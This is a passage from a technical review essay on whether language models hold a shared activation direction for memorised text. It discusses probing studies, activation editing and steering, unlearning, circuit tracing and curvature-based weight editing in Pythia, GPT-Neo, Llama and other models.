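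Ranjan and colleagues see two possible explanations. Either membership leaves only a weak trace in large models, or the trace is inside the model and attacks based on outputs miss it. To look for an internal trace, they fine-tune a model on question-and-answer pairs, then change its weights by one small step that makes a given answer less likely. Before and after the step, they record the loss, the answer's raw score and the activation's projection onto a random direction. They also record how far the activation moves. A classifier using these seven numbers reached AUCs between 0.90 and 0.9998 on three models.

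However, their non-members were facts from after the model's pre-training or questions paired with wrong answers, so the classifier could have separated familiar truths from errors and unfamiliar facts instead of detecting membership. The three numbers recorded before the step also gave an AUC of 0.95 on their own in Llama-3.2 1B, and two of them measure how well the model predicts the answer. The result therefore gives little reason to think that activations contain a membership signal beyond predictability.

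*CheckMIABench* (2026) offers a much cleaner test. It takes Pythia models at training step 97,000, shortly before the end of their first pass through the data, and compares texts used before that step (members) with texts used after it. Three kinds of classifier trained on the text alone found no difference between the groups. One attack, MoPe, makes small changes to the model itself. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 2.5 times as many members as guessing would in the 70-million-parameter model, but its advantage shrank in larger models. Training a linear probe on this split would be a natural next step.

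*From Representation to Readout* (October 2026) proposes a way to measure how extra training changes a membership signal. It separates changes specific to members from changes that also affect non-members, then distinguishes between membership information that can be decoded from a layer and information the model reads out. The second distinction would help answer the separate question of whether a model uses what a probe detects.

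### A direction for training order

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2026) found much stronger evidence of a linear trace of exposure by controlling what a model learned and when. The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about them. A question might read "When was sjdhf born?" They split the people into six groups that did not differ systematically in date or topic, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each group's questions.

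They then asked a question that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activation at the last token. At layer 13 of 16, they averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a direction from the latest group to the earliest. The averages fell in the order of training, roughly along a straight line. The choice of direction guarantees little more than the positions of the two end groups. The four groups in between had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in the right order by luck, and the same order appeared in four separate fine-tuning runs with different names. The lines were also roughly parallel across runs, which led Krasheninnikov and colleagues to suspect that the direction already existed before fine-tuning.

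A linear probe could also classify individual names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the names from the first and last groups, and it classified the other 20 per cent with over 90 per cent accuracy. This is equivalent to the held-out-passage test, because the probe had never seen the test names. Probes for neighbouring groups were less accurate. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was about 85 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B with a lighter form of fine-tuning.

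The signal depends on the order of training. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the groups were mixed from the start, when the model lacked the fine-tuning, and when the probe's labels were shuffled.

The direction mostly tracks how recently the model trained on a name. Retraining on an old group moved its average to the most recent end. More training on a group also moved it toward that end, and groups the model had not yet seen lay at the other. But recency can't be the whole explanation. After 30 further passes through all the groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63 per cent of the time, although the model had by then seen both equally recently.

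### Does the direction measure confidence?

A model might simply be more confident about names it has seen recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this more carefully than the published memorisation studies did. For each example, they measured seven features of the model's output, including its entropy and the highest raw score. They grouped the probe's training examples into bins with similar values on all seven features, then discarded examples until each bin held as many early names as late ones. Detecting confidence would do little to help a new probe trained on the remaining examples.

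Accuracy hardly changed. Only two of the last ten tokens showed a larger drop from balancing than from discarding examples at random. Balancing six features of the activations, including their length and largest value, affected accuracy at the same two tokens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also sampled 20 continuations from each position to measure confidence over longer stretches of text. Balancing those measures lowered accuracy by a few percentage points in most positions, far too little to explain the result. They report that differences in loss do not explain it either.

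They balanced the examples used to train the probe but not the ones used to test it, so a probe that still relied slightly on confidence could score higher because of it. They also acknowledge that the direction, along with related findings about known and unknown names, might reflect a form of confidence that their measures miss. Even so, a memorisation study that passed the same checks would be much more convincing than the existing ones.

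### From names to passages

A linear direction can therefore represent exposure history and generalise to new examples. But the experiment used names, and a model can recognise a name without being able to recite text about it. The main tests also used question wording that was new to the model.

In an experiment closer to testing memory for particular texts, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every name in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. They then tested whether a probe could identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared. Accuracy was only about 60 per cent, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. An individual text thus seems to leave a much weaker trace than a name, which is consistent with the low AUCs for membership on random splits. The number of exposures probably matters too. Each name in the main experiment appeared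 20 times (in four questions over five passes), whereas Pythia models are trained on most texts in the Pile only once or twice.

The probes trained on licences were probably detecting something other than this direction, unless a model as small as Pythia-70M has no such direction. The model had seen the licences many times and the paraphrases never, so the probes could have found it. But they should then also have flagged the launch codes that Rupa and Andy had just planted in Pythia-70M, which would lie at the most recent end, and accuracy on those was close to chance.

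Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the signal. They took a model that had learned the names in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It was right 79.8 per cent of the time on names left out of the fine-tuning. They do not claim that models use the signal in ordinary operation.

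## Experiments that remove or add the direction

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the training stage in their model's activations with a probe, but had to fine-tune the model before it could output that stage, so a probe can evidently detect information that a model isn't using. To test whether a model uses a direction when it reproduces memorised text, researchers change the activations along that direction while the model runs.

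### Readable directions and used directions

The two standard edits are projecting out a direction $w$, as described earlier, and steering, which adds the same vector $v$ to every activation:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets which way the activation moves. The vector $v$ is often the difference between two class means.

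In the earlier two-number example, $w$ was (0.8, 0.6), the first memorised passage was at (5, 10) and its control was at (1, 7). Projecting out $w$ moves both to (−3, 4), so the probe gives them the same score. Whether the model still recites the passage depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they score the next memorised word by projecting the activation onto (−0.6, 0.8), the score is 5 before and after the edit. If they use only the first number, the score falls from 5 to −3.

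More generally, let $g$ be the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in the activation. For a small edit, projecting out $w$ changes the log-probability by about

$$\Delta \log p \approx -(w \cdot h)(w \cdot g)$$

Training a probe tends to make $w \cdot h$ larger for memorised text than for the controls. It does not constrain $w \cdot g$, which can be zero even if the probe is always right. Slonski compares such a probe to someone looking for wheel tracks on a dirt road. The tracks show that a car has passed, but removing them does not change where it went.

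An edit can also stop recitation just by damaging the model. A convincing experiment should therefore show that the edit barely affects unmemorised text and that an equally large edit along an unrelated direction does not stop recitation.

### One edit stops recitation and another barely affects it

Slonski edited Pythia 1B along the directions of his probes, which he had trained on tokens labelled by a single neuron. He squared the projection:

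$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)^2\,w$$

Squaring is meant to protect unmemorised text. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, a memorised passage with a projection of 10 along $w$ loses all 10, while a control with a projection of 5 loses only 2.5. Ordinary projecting out would subtract 10 from the first and 5 from the second.

The best strength could differ between layers and between types of activation, so Slonski searched for a good combination with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the better candidates and keeps the best. Slonski set it to find strengths that would raise the loss on memorised text to the level of unmemorised text without changing the loss on unmemorised text. The final edit achieved this almost exactly. Before the edit, the model predicted "nation" with near certainty in Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation". Afterwards, its top five predictions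 were "house" (22 per cent), "place", "world", "home" and "city".

Rupa and Andy got a very different result when they used ordinary projection to remove one probe direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, where the held-out gap was largest. The gap fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the memorised passages lost only 0.053 to 0.116 nats of log-probability per token. A loss of 0.116 nats would lower the average chance of each correct token in the MIT licence from about 54 to 48 per cent. For the controls, that average chance is below 5 per cent.

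The remaining gap of +0.161 may not reflect any signal. If the paraphrase baseline stayed at or below its earlier limit of 0.357, held-out accuracy after the edit was at most 0.518, close to chance. The probe could probably no longer detect the signal at layer 4, although the model still recited almost as before.

| | Slonski | Rupa and Andy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 1B | Pythia-70M |
| Place of the edit | Many layers, several types of activation | Layer 4 |
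| Edit | Subtracts a squared projection | Removes the projection |
| Strength | Tuned for the desired result | Fixed |
| Effect on memorised text | Loss rises to the level of unmemorised text | Log-probability falls by at most 0.116 nats per token |

### Layers, strength and damage

Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two models belong to the same family and the held-out gap is about as large in Pythia-1B as in Pythia-70M. However, no one has published a test of either edit on the model used for the other.

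The number of layers edited is a more plausible explanation, because the signal came back after Rupa and Andy removed it. In the May version of their paper, the edit at layer 4 reduced the gap at layer 5 from +0.42 to +0.14, but the gap at layer 6 was +0.42, slightly higher than at the same layer without the edit. The revision also describes a partial recovery by layer 6. Later layers must have reconstructed the signal from other parts of the activation, and the model could have used the reconstructed signal to recite memorised text.

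Rupa and Andy tested this in another experiment in the May version. They removed a probe direction, fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until new probes failed at all six layers, which took up to six directions. The Apache licence lost 0.39 nats. If this figure is per token, the average chance of each correct token fell from about 61 to 41 per cent. Editing every layer therefore had a larger effect than editing one, but a much smaller effect than Slonski's edit.

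They also tried removing three directions, chosen mainly because the two groups differed greatly along them. The Apache licence then lost 4.46 nats, enough to end recitation, yet a newly fitted probe still had an accuracy of about 0.70. The earlier edit hid the signal better but did far less harm to recitation, which is hard to explain if the model recites by using the directions that probes find.

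Slonski presents the outcome as evidence that the probe's direction has a causal role, but he tuned the edit with a genetic algorithm that searched for this outcome, and he does not describe using separate passages for tuning and testing. The squared projection also makes the edit largest where the probe's output is high. If the probe is accurate, most of the damage will therefore fall on memorised text, even if the model does not use the probe's direction. A researcher could test for this by moving each activation by the same amount as before, but along a random direction.

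The new predictions in the example from King's speech are sensible, which gives some reason to think that the edit did more than damage the model. The edit also seems to have done more than lower the model's confidence, because "nation" dropped out of the top five predictions. Lower confidence alone would have flattened the probabilities but left "nation" in first place.

Still, recitation is easy to disrupt. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model, for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. They picked steering vectors at random from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had about 131,000 entries, so most of the vectors had no obvious connection to memorisation.

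In 100 runs, strong steering consistently reduced the overlap with the original text, whichever layer was edited. No particular vector stood out. With a vector associated with San Francisco, the model rewrote the opening of *Harry Potter* as a description of a chilly morning in that city. Adding or subtracting a vector reduced recitation in both cases, whereas a true memorisation direction should reduce it in one case and increase it in the other, unless recitation is already at its maximum.

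Steering also reduced the quality of the output. Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was on average 1.9 times as high for steered text as for normal output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means less predictable text. On a paraphrasing task, a score for similarity in meaning fell from 59 to between 42 and 50, and editing the earliest layer gave the worst results. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, also suppresses verbatim memorisation in Pythia models and GPT-2 XL.

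Slonski's edit was much more selective than random steering, since it left the loss on unmemorised text almost unchanged. But the squared projection could explain that selectivity, so Rupa and Andy's result is the better evidence on whether the model needs the direction. The most useful next experiment would be to project out Slonski's directions at every layer of Pythia 1B, with no strengths to tune, and compare the result with random directions.

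### One direction to detect, another to correct

Zhang and colleagues start from the view that recognising recitation and preventing it are different tasks that may need different directions. Their method reads the activation along a probe direction $u$ and changes it along a steering direction $v$:

$$h' = h - \beta\,(u \cdot h)\,v$$

Projecting out is the special case in which $u$ and $v$ are the same unit vector and $\beta$ = 1.

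To find the two directions, they first use the reference-model comparison $\omega_t$ to pick out the tokens that the target model predicts better than a model with less exposure to the passage. For small edits, the total change in log-probability at these positions is about

$$-\beta \sum_t (u \cdot h_t)(g_t \cdot v) = -\beta\,u^\top M v, \qquad M = \sum_t h_t\,g_t^\top$$

A large value of $u^\top M v$ therefore means a large reduction in recall. The probe should also respond weakly to ordinary text, so they hold its average squared response at the remaining positions fixed. If $C$ is the average of $h_t h_t^\top$ there, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix for numerical stability, the problem is to maximise

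$$u^\top M v \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top C u = 1, \quad \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

This has an exact solution. If $C = LL^\top$, the unit vectors $p$ and $q$ that maximise $p^\top L^{-1} M q$ are the leading left and right singular vectors of $L^{-1}M$. Then $v = q$ and $u = (L^\top)^{-1} p$.

Suppose every memorised activation points along $a$ and every gradient points along $b$. Then $v$ points along $b$ and $u$ along $C^{-1}a$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, projecting out $u$ has no first-order effect on recitation, even though $u$ detects it perfectly. Using $u$ to set the size of the edit and $v$ to set its direction reduces recitation. A model like this would give the same result as Rupa and Andy's experiment at layer 4.

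Zhang and colleagues apply the correction only when the probe's response passes a threshold. They tested it on TinyMem, a set of small models built for research on memorisation, and on several larger models.

| Model and text | Reproduction, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyMem, mathematics with noise | 34.6% → 0% | Accuracy 97.0% → 97.0% |
| TinyMem, language with noise | 17.6% → 0% | Perplexity 57.7 → 63.1 |
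| Pythia-2.8B, the Pile | 52.9% → 6.9% | Perplexity 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, the Pile | 89.3% → 7.0% | Perplexity 19.5 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics answers, two runs | 85–88% → 42–51% | Accuracy 59–60% → 47–54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical texts | 91.3% → 2.7% | Perplexity 1.1 → 20.9 |

The edit raises perplexity by 30 per cent in Pythia-2.8B and 50 per cent in Pythia-6.9B, and on medical texts it leaves Qwen2.5-7B almost unable to predict even the control documents. Only the TinyMem results in the table use the exact solution. For Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler pair of directions that contrasts high-scoring positions with the rest and omits the adjustment by $C$.

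They ran a version of the control missing from Slonski's experiment, choosing the calibration positions on TinyMem at random instead of by $\omega_t$. In the two "backdoor" settings, the models originally reproduced 99 to 100 per cent of the memorised sequences. The edit based on random positions reduced this to between 21 and 31 per cent, while the edit based on $\omega_t$ reduced it to zero. Much of the suppression in these settings therefore doesn't depend on choosing positions by $\omega_t$, but eliminating the remaining reproduction does.

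Their probe also responds to ordinary text. With the single-token threshold, it triggered a correction at least once in 97 per cent of memorised sequences in Pythia-2.8B, but also in 78 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ordinary sequences, the model's prediction changed from correct to wrong for 5.8 per cent of tokens. Requiring two consecutive high readings reduced the share of ordinary sequences affected to 50 per cent and kept most of the suppression.

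The steering direction is also weak evidence about how the model stores memorised text. Zhang and colleagues choose it to lower the probability of particular tokens, and the gradient would give such a direction for any text, memorised or not. Steering along a direction specific to memorisation should not affect the model's predictions on other text, but the rise in perplexity suggests that steering along theirs does.

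### When recitation stops but the trace remains

The opposite experiment is to stop the model from reciting memorised text and check whether a probe still detects the signal. The general aim, called unlearning, is to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text.

Rupa and Andy tried five published unlearning methods on a toy model that had memorised one launch code. Four of them reduced the code's probability to almost zero, and the probe's accuracy was still 1.000 every time. This result has little value, because a probe can hardly fail when it has only one memorised text to recognise.

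The other toy model, with nine memorised codes and nine projects whose codes kept changing, allows a proper held-out test. Applying MEMIT, a method that edits the weights storing an association, reduced recall from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but the probe's best accuracy stayed at 1.000. The recall figure is a minimum, apparently over the nine codes, so some codes may have kept a higher probability.

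Distillation was more informative. Rupa and Andy trained a second model, the teacher, on all eighteen projects with new random codes in every epoch, so it had no fixed code to memorise. They then trained the original model to match the teacher's predictions.

| Toy model | Accuracy after layer 3 | Accuracy after layer 4 (the last) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After MEMIT | 0.994 | 1.000 |
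| After distillation | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| Teacher | 0.589 | 0.533 |

This result suggests that the probe detects something left over from the earlier training, not just the model's current confidence. The teacher should be equally unsure about all eighteen codes, and the distilled model learned to make the same predictions. If the probe detected only current confidence, its accuracy should have fallen to about the teacher's level. What it detects could still be a trace of the model's former confidence, in a part of the activation that no longer affects its predictions.

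The toy model has room for such a trace. Its parameter counts imply that each activation has 128 dimensions, but it predicts only 43 different characters. At the last layer, at least 85 dimensions therefore have no effect on the characters' scores, except possibly through the final rescaling. A probe can still read information stored in those dimensions.

Editing three of the toy model's 32 attention heads, those with the largest effect on recall, suppressed recitation as effectively as editing the whole residual stream. The probe's accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.89, so parts of the model other than those that produce the code also carry the signal.

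The evidence from Pythia-70M is weaker. Unlearning, weight editing and distillation left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged, mostly at 0.929, but this is also the 95th percentile of accuracy with shuffled labels when the researcher picks the best layer. These results are consistent with a surviving signal but not clearly better than chance.

In the single-code toy model, retraining on the code restored it after one to three steps, depending on which weights Rupa and Andy had edited. Without knowing how many steps a model needs to learn the code for the first time, we can't tell from the fast relearning how much of the memory had survived.

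### When accuracy falls below chance

Rupa and Andy then tried to remove the signal by training. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, repeatedly fits a probe and penalises any difference it finds between a memorised passage and its control. If $d_{\ell,i}$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ at layer $\ell$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell,i} (w_\ell \cdot d_{\ell,i})^2$$

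where $\lambda$ sets how much weight it has. A second term in the objective preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

In Pythia-70M, the training reduced recall by 3.25 nats, to about a twenty-sixth of the original chance per token, while raising the loss on other text by only 0.055 nats. A trained edit at all six layers can therefore stop even this small model from reciting, which is further evidence that model size doesn't explain the conflict with Slonski. The result does not prove that the model was using the probe's directions, because training also changes other parts of the computation.

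A probe accuracy of 0.1 is as far from guessing as 0.9, because swapping the probe's two labels turns one into the other. The revision corrects Rupa and Andy's interpretation from May, when they reported that the method pushed the held-out probe "below random chance" and treated this as a stronger form of erasure.

An edit can reverse a fixed probe's predictions. Suppose that memorised passages project to 10 and controls to 5, with the threshold at 7.5. If training moves the memorised passages to 5 and the controls to 10, the old probe misclassifies every passage, although the groups are as far apart as before.

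A reversed order can't explain below-chance accuracy in a newly fitted probe, because the new probe would learn that order. One possible explanation is the same cancellation that can push the paraphrase baseline below chance. If three pairs differ by 4, 5 and 9 along $w$ and the edit removes the average difference of 6, the remaining differences are −2, −1 and 3. These add up to zero, so any two of them have a sum opposite in sign to the third, and a probe fitted to two pairs gets the held-out pair wrong.

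The revision gives both the raw accuracy and the accuracy after correcting the sign:

| Model | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, layer 4 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 21 | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B, layers 24 and 28 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

These figures are evidence against complete erasure, but the corrected ones don't show that a common memorisation direction survived. The GPT-2 Medium result comes from removing two directions, chosen partly to capture the difference between the class means. If this removes the mean difference, the held-out test will tend to give reversed answers even if the passages have nothing in common. Swapping the labels would then work on the passages used for the edit but not on new ones. A fair test would apply the corrected probe to memorised passages that weren't used for the edit.

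The experiment that removed up to six directions across all layers may also have left a reversed signal at some layers. The May version gives only the highest raw accuracy, 0.52, which does not rule out accuracy well below chance at other layers.

### Reasoning and recall

A direction with a similar name has much clearer effects on behaviour, but it separates two kinds of question. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that require reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", with questions that require a known fact, such as the capital of the United States. The direction is the mean activation for the reasoning questions minus the mean for the fact questions, measured at the last token before the answer. The two groups were linearly separable in four model families, across several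 subjects and in English and Chinese.

They then steered the models towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for fact questions, tuning the strength on separate examples. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, Gemma2-9B's accuracy rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning part and from 37.5 to 50.1 per cent on the factual part. Most other gains were smaller, and accuracy did not improve in two cases.

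A further test used 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. Because all the original answers were wrong, any edit that changed them could have improved accuracy.

None of this requires the model to recite a passage. It can name the capital of the United States after reading the fact in thousands of different sentences, without having memorised any of them word for word. Hong and colleagues would also place a mathematics problem in the reasoning group even if the model had memorised the problem and its solution verbatim. They define memorisation as failing on changed versions of familiar problems, and say that how this relates to counterfactual memorisation remains open.

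Hong and colleagues come closest to testing recitation when they compare two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K is a standard public set that models may have seen in training, and GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers and other details in its problems. Steering away from reasoning hurt performance more on GSM-Symbolic, and a small amount of this steering slightly improved performance on GSM8K. They suggest that the models partly remember the GSM8K answers. The changed problems may also be harder, and therefore more sensitive to any loss of reasoning ability.

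Idioms are closer to verbatim memory because their wording is fixed. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied the same method to idiom tasks and found that steering towards memorisation often helped slightly more than steering towards reasoning. If steering either way can help, a small gain is weak evidence about what the direction represents. A more direct test would project the recited licences and their paraphrases onto Hong and colleagues' direction. Both are legal prose and neither asks a question, so there is no particular reason to expect the direction to separate them.

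## What tracing recall inside the model shows

A researcher can train a probe without knowing how the model produces the text. Tracing studies start from a recited passage and work out which tokens, layers and weights produced each word. They don't test for a memorisation direction, but they suggest whether to expect one. A shared direction is likely if every recitation depends on the same mechanism inside the model, and less likely if each passage has its own.

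### Planting a passage and tracing its words

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained a model to memorise chosen passages instead of searching for passages it had already memorised. They took a partly trained Pythia model and continued its training twice on the same data, except that in one run they inserted new passages at regular intervals. Each passage was 256 tokens long and came from web text published after the Pile. This produced an exposed model that could reproduce inserted passages verbatim and a control model that had not been trained on them.

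Researchers tested what a recited word depends on by giving a passage's opening to a model that had been trained on the passage, then replacing the activation at one token and layer with one from a random text. If this changed a recited word, that word had depended on the original activation. In a model with 160 million parameters, fewer and fewer words depended on the opening as the recitation went on. The other words often depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening bracket before it. No single activation in the opening determined the whole passage.

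Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in its explainer *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with the start of its first chapter heading. Each word the model recites becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a single activation doesn't have to hold the whole book, which it could hardly do.

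Huang and colleagues also copied activations from the exposed model into the control model while both read the same opening. They excluded the recited tokens that the control model could predict anyway, about a quarter of the total. Copying the last layer's activations made the control model produce the right next token 85 per cent of the time, but it almost never got the first four tokens right.

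They then tested how far each layer's contribution depended on weights that had changed during exposure. For an MLP, they computed

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the success rate when the control model's MLP receives the exposed model's input, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate when the researchers also copy the MLP's output, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when they copy neither. $R$ was above 0.5 in most layers. The control model's own weights could therefore do more than half of the work, although it had never seen the passage. $R$ fell to about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3, which probably store some of the memorised information.

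Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is partly ordinary language modelling, with the model filling the gaps between the tokens it has memorised. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap between recall and calculation in small models trained on four-digit sums, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. When a model had memorised a wrong answer, they could still read the correct first digit from a middle layer about half the time, and the memorised digit replaced it only at the last layer.

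These results make it unlikely that a single direction produces the whole recitation. They don't rule out a direction that marks text as recited, because the experiments trace where the content of a passage comes from. The results would look the same if every activation also carried the same signal that the text is familiar.

The design would, however, allow a much better probing experiment than any published so far. A researcher could record both models' activations on the same planted passages and train a probe to distinguish the exposed model's activations from the control model's. Because the passages would be identical, the probe could not rely on differences in topic, vocabulary, date or authorship. The researcher would still have to test the probe on text that neither model had trained on, in case it had learned some general difference between the models, and account for each model's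 confidence in the text.

### One attention head for many passages

Other studies have found parts of a model that seem to matter for many memorised passages. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examines GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model. The researchers collected 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly from the first 50, and compared them with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 tokens of the continuation right. For each group, they computed how strongly the loss responded to small changes in each weight. For memorised paragraphs, the response was more concentrated in the lower layers, and one attention head in layer 1 stood out.

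This head attends mainly to rare words. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token is. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may look up a paragraph by the rare words in its opening. In one case, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

Florian Eichin and colleagues report a similar result for Pythia in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In models of up to a billion parameters, they could stop the model from reciting their sampled sequences by intervening on one early attention head.

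A shared head does not imply a shared direction. Leaving out its final output matrix, an attention head adds to the residual stream a vector of the form

$$\sum_j a_j V h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of an earlier token, $a_j$ is the share of attention it receives and $V$ is a fixed matrix. A licence and a speech contain different rare words, so the head would write a different vector for each. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a related arrangement in one-layer models, whose heads specialise in particular positions and supply reusable features to the MLP.

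The attention head in GPT-Neo is also a poor candidate for a memorisation detector, because Stoehr and colleagues measured its tendency to attend to rare words across all their paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised. If their signature hypothesis is right, I expect the early layers to contain many directions, each specific to a passage.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

A switch that controls when the model recites would be a better candidate for a shared direction. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for one in GPT-Neo 125M. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite and shortened each opening until the model's output no longer matched the passage. They searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between the model's components that account for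 most of a given behaviour.

The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections, or 0.43 per cent of the total, and the one for continuing had 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also impaired continuing, reducing the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97 to 13 per cent. The continuing circuit worked much less well for starting.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model recites, while the memorised passages are spread through the model. Such a trigger could well produce a direction shared across memorised passages. But it should then be possible to start recitation as well as stop it, and they had much more success stopping it. On code from GitHub, disrupting the circuit that continues a recitation reduced accuracy on memorised tokens from 78 to 10 per cent. Activating that circuit in text that had diverged from the memorised passage raised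 accuracy only from 10 to 13 per cent. Stopping recitation is weak evidence for a trigger, because even randomly chosen steering vectors can do it.

The findings also call for caution because both circuits performed poorly when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from their matched examples. Many of the passages were also formulaic biographies. In one about a South Korean fencer, the "decision to recite" was a choice between ending the sentence and continuing with "who". The circuit may therefore have more to do with sentence patterns than with memory. A circuit with few connections can also still involve many directions, since each connection carries a whole vector, which can differ for every passage.

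### Guessed text and recalled text

Language models may memorise formulaic biographies and famous speeches in different ways. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether different kinds of memorised text produce different attention patterns. They recorded how strongly each token attended to every earlier one in Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, and trained image-recognition networks to sort these patterns into categories.

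They first tried the categories from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, which separate frequently repeated text, text that follows a pattern, and everything else the model can reproduce. The networks often misclassified text under this scheme. The worst category had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 64.7 out of 100. A simpler scheme reached 89.0. Its categories are unmemorised text, "guess", where roughly half or more of the continuation can be worked out from the opening, and "recall", for the remaining memorised text. The number of copies in the training data did not seem to create a separate kind of memorisation.

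In Pythia 12B, the patterns that identified guessed text were strongest in the lower layers, around layer 6. Those for recalled text were strongest at the last layer, where tokens attended mainly to their close neighbours. Dentan and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. They argue that this explains why Stoehr and colleagues linked recall to the lower layers.

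That can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text and still found that the lower layers mattered most. The two results may be compatible if an early head identifies the passage, later layers complete the words, and only the later stage looks distinctive in the attention patterns. The networks may also have identified guessed text by its repetition, which would be visible whether or not the model had memorised the text.

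If there are two kinds of memorisation, guessing and recall, a single direction is less likely to separate memorised text from new text. Suppose guessed text adds a vector $g$ to the activation, recalled text adds a vector $r$ at right angles to $g$, and new text adds neither. A probe trained only on recalled text would find $r$ and miss every guessed passage, although a probe trained on both kinds could detect both. If $g$ and $r$ pointed in opposite directions instead, no flat boundary would work, because new text would lie between the two kinds of memorised text.

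The difference in depth causes another problem, because the best layer for recalled text may be a poor choice for guessed text. It might also help explain why Rupa and Andy's probe recognised different types of text at different layers. A direct test would be to train a probe on recalled text and score it on guessed text, then do the reverse.

### Separating memorisation in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) separates memorisation from other abilities in the model's weights instead of its activations. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. A small change $\delta$ along a weight direction with curvature $\kappa$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\delta^2$.

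For a single memorised passage, some weight directions have high curvature because small changes along them ruin the recitation. But these directions differ between passages. Suppose that each of 100 passages has a curvature of 50 along its own direction and 5 along a direction they all share. Averaged over the 100 passages, the curvature is only 0.5 along each passage's own direction but still 5 along the shared one. Memorisation should therefore be concentrated in directions with low average curvature.

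To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues collected the activations $a$ entering a weight matrix $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output. They then computed the eigenvectors of two averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the component of $W$ along $u_i v_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they did this in the MLPs of three layers.

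After the edit, the share of text the model could reproduce fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent on a set of training passages and from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent on historical quotations. Choosing which layers to edit required some labelled passages, but the edit itself did not. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and some abilities declined much more than others.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
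|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
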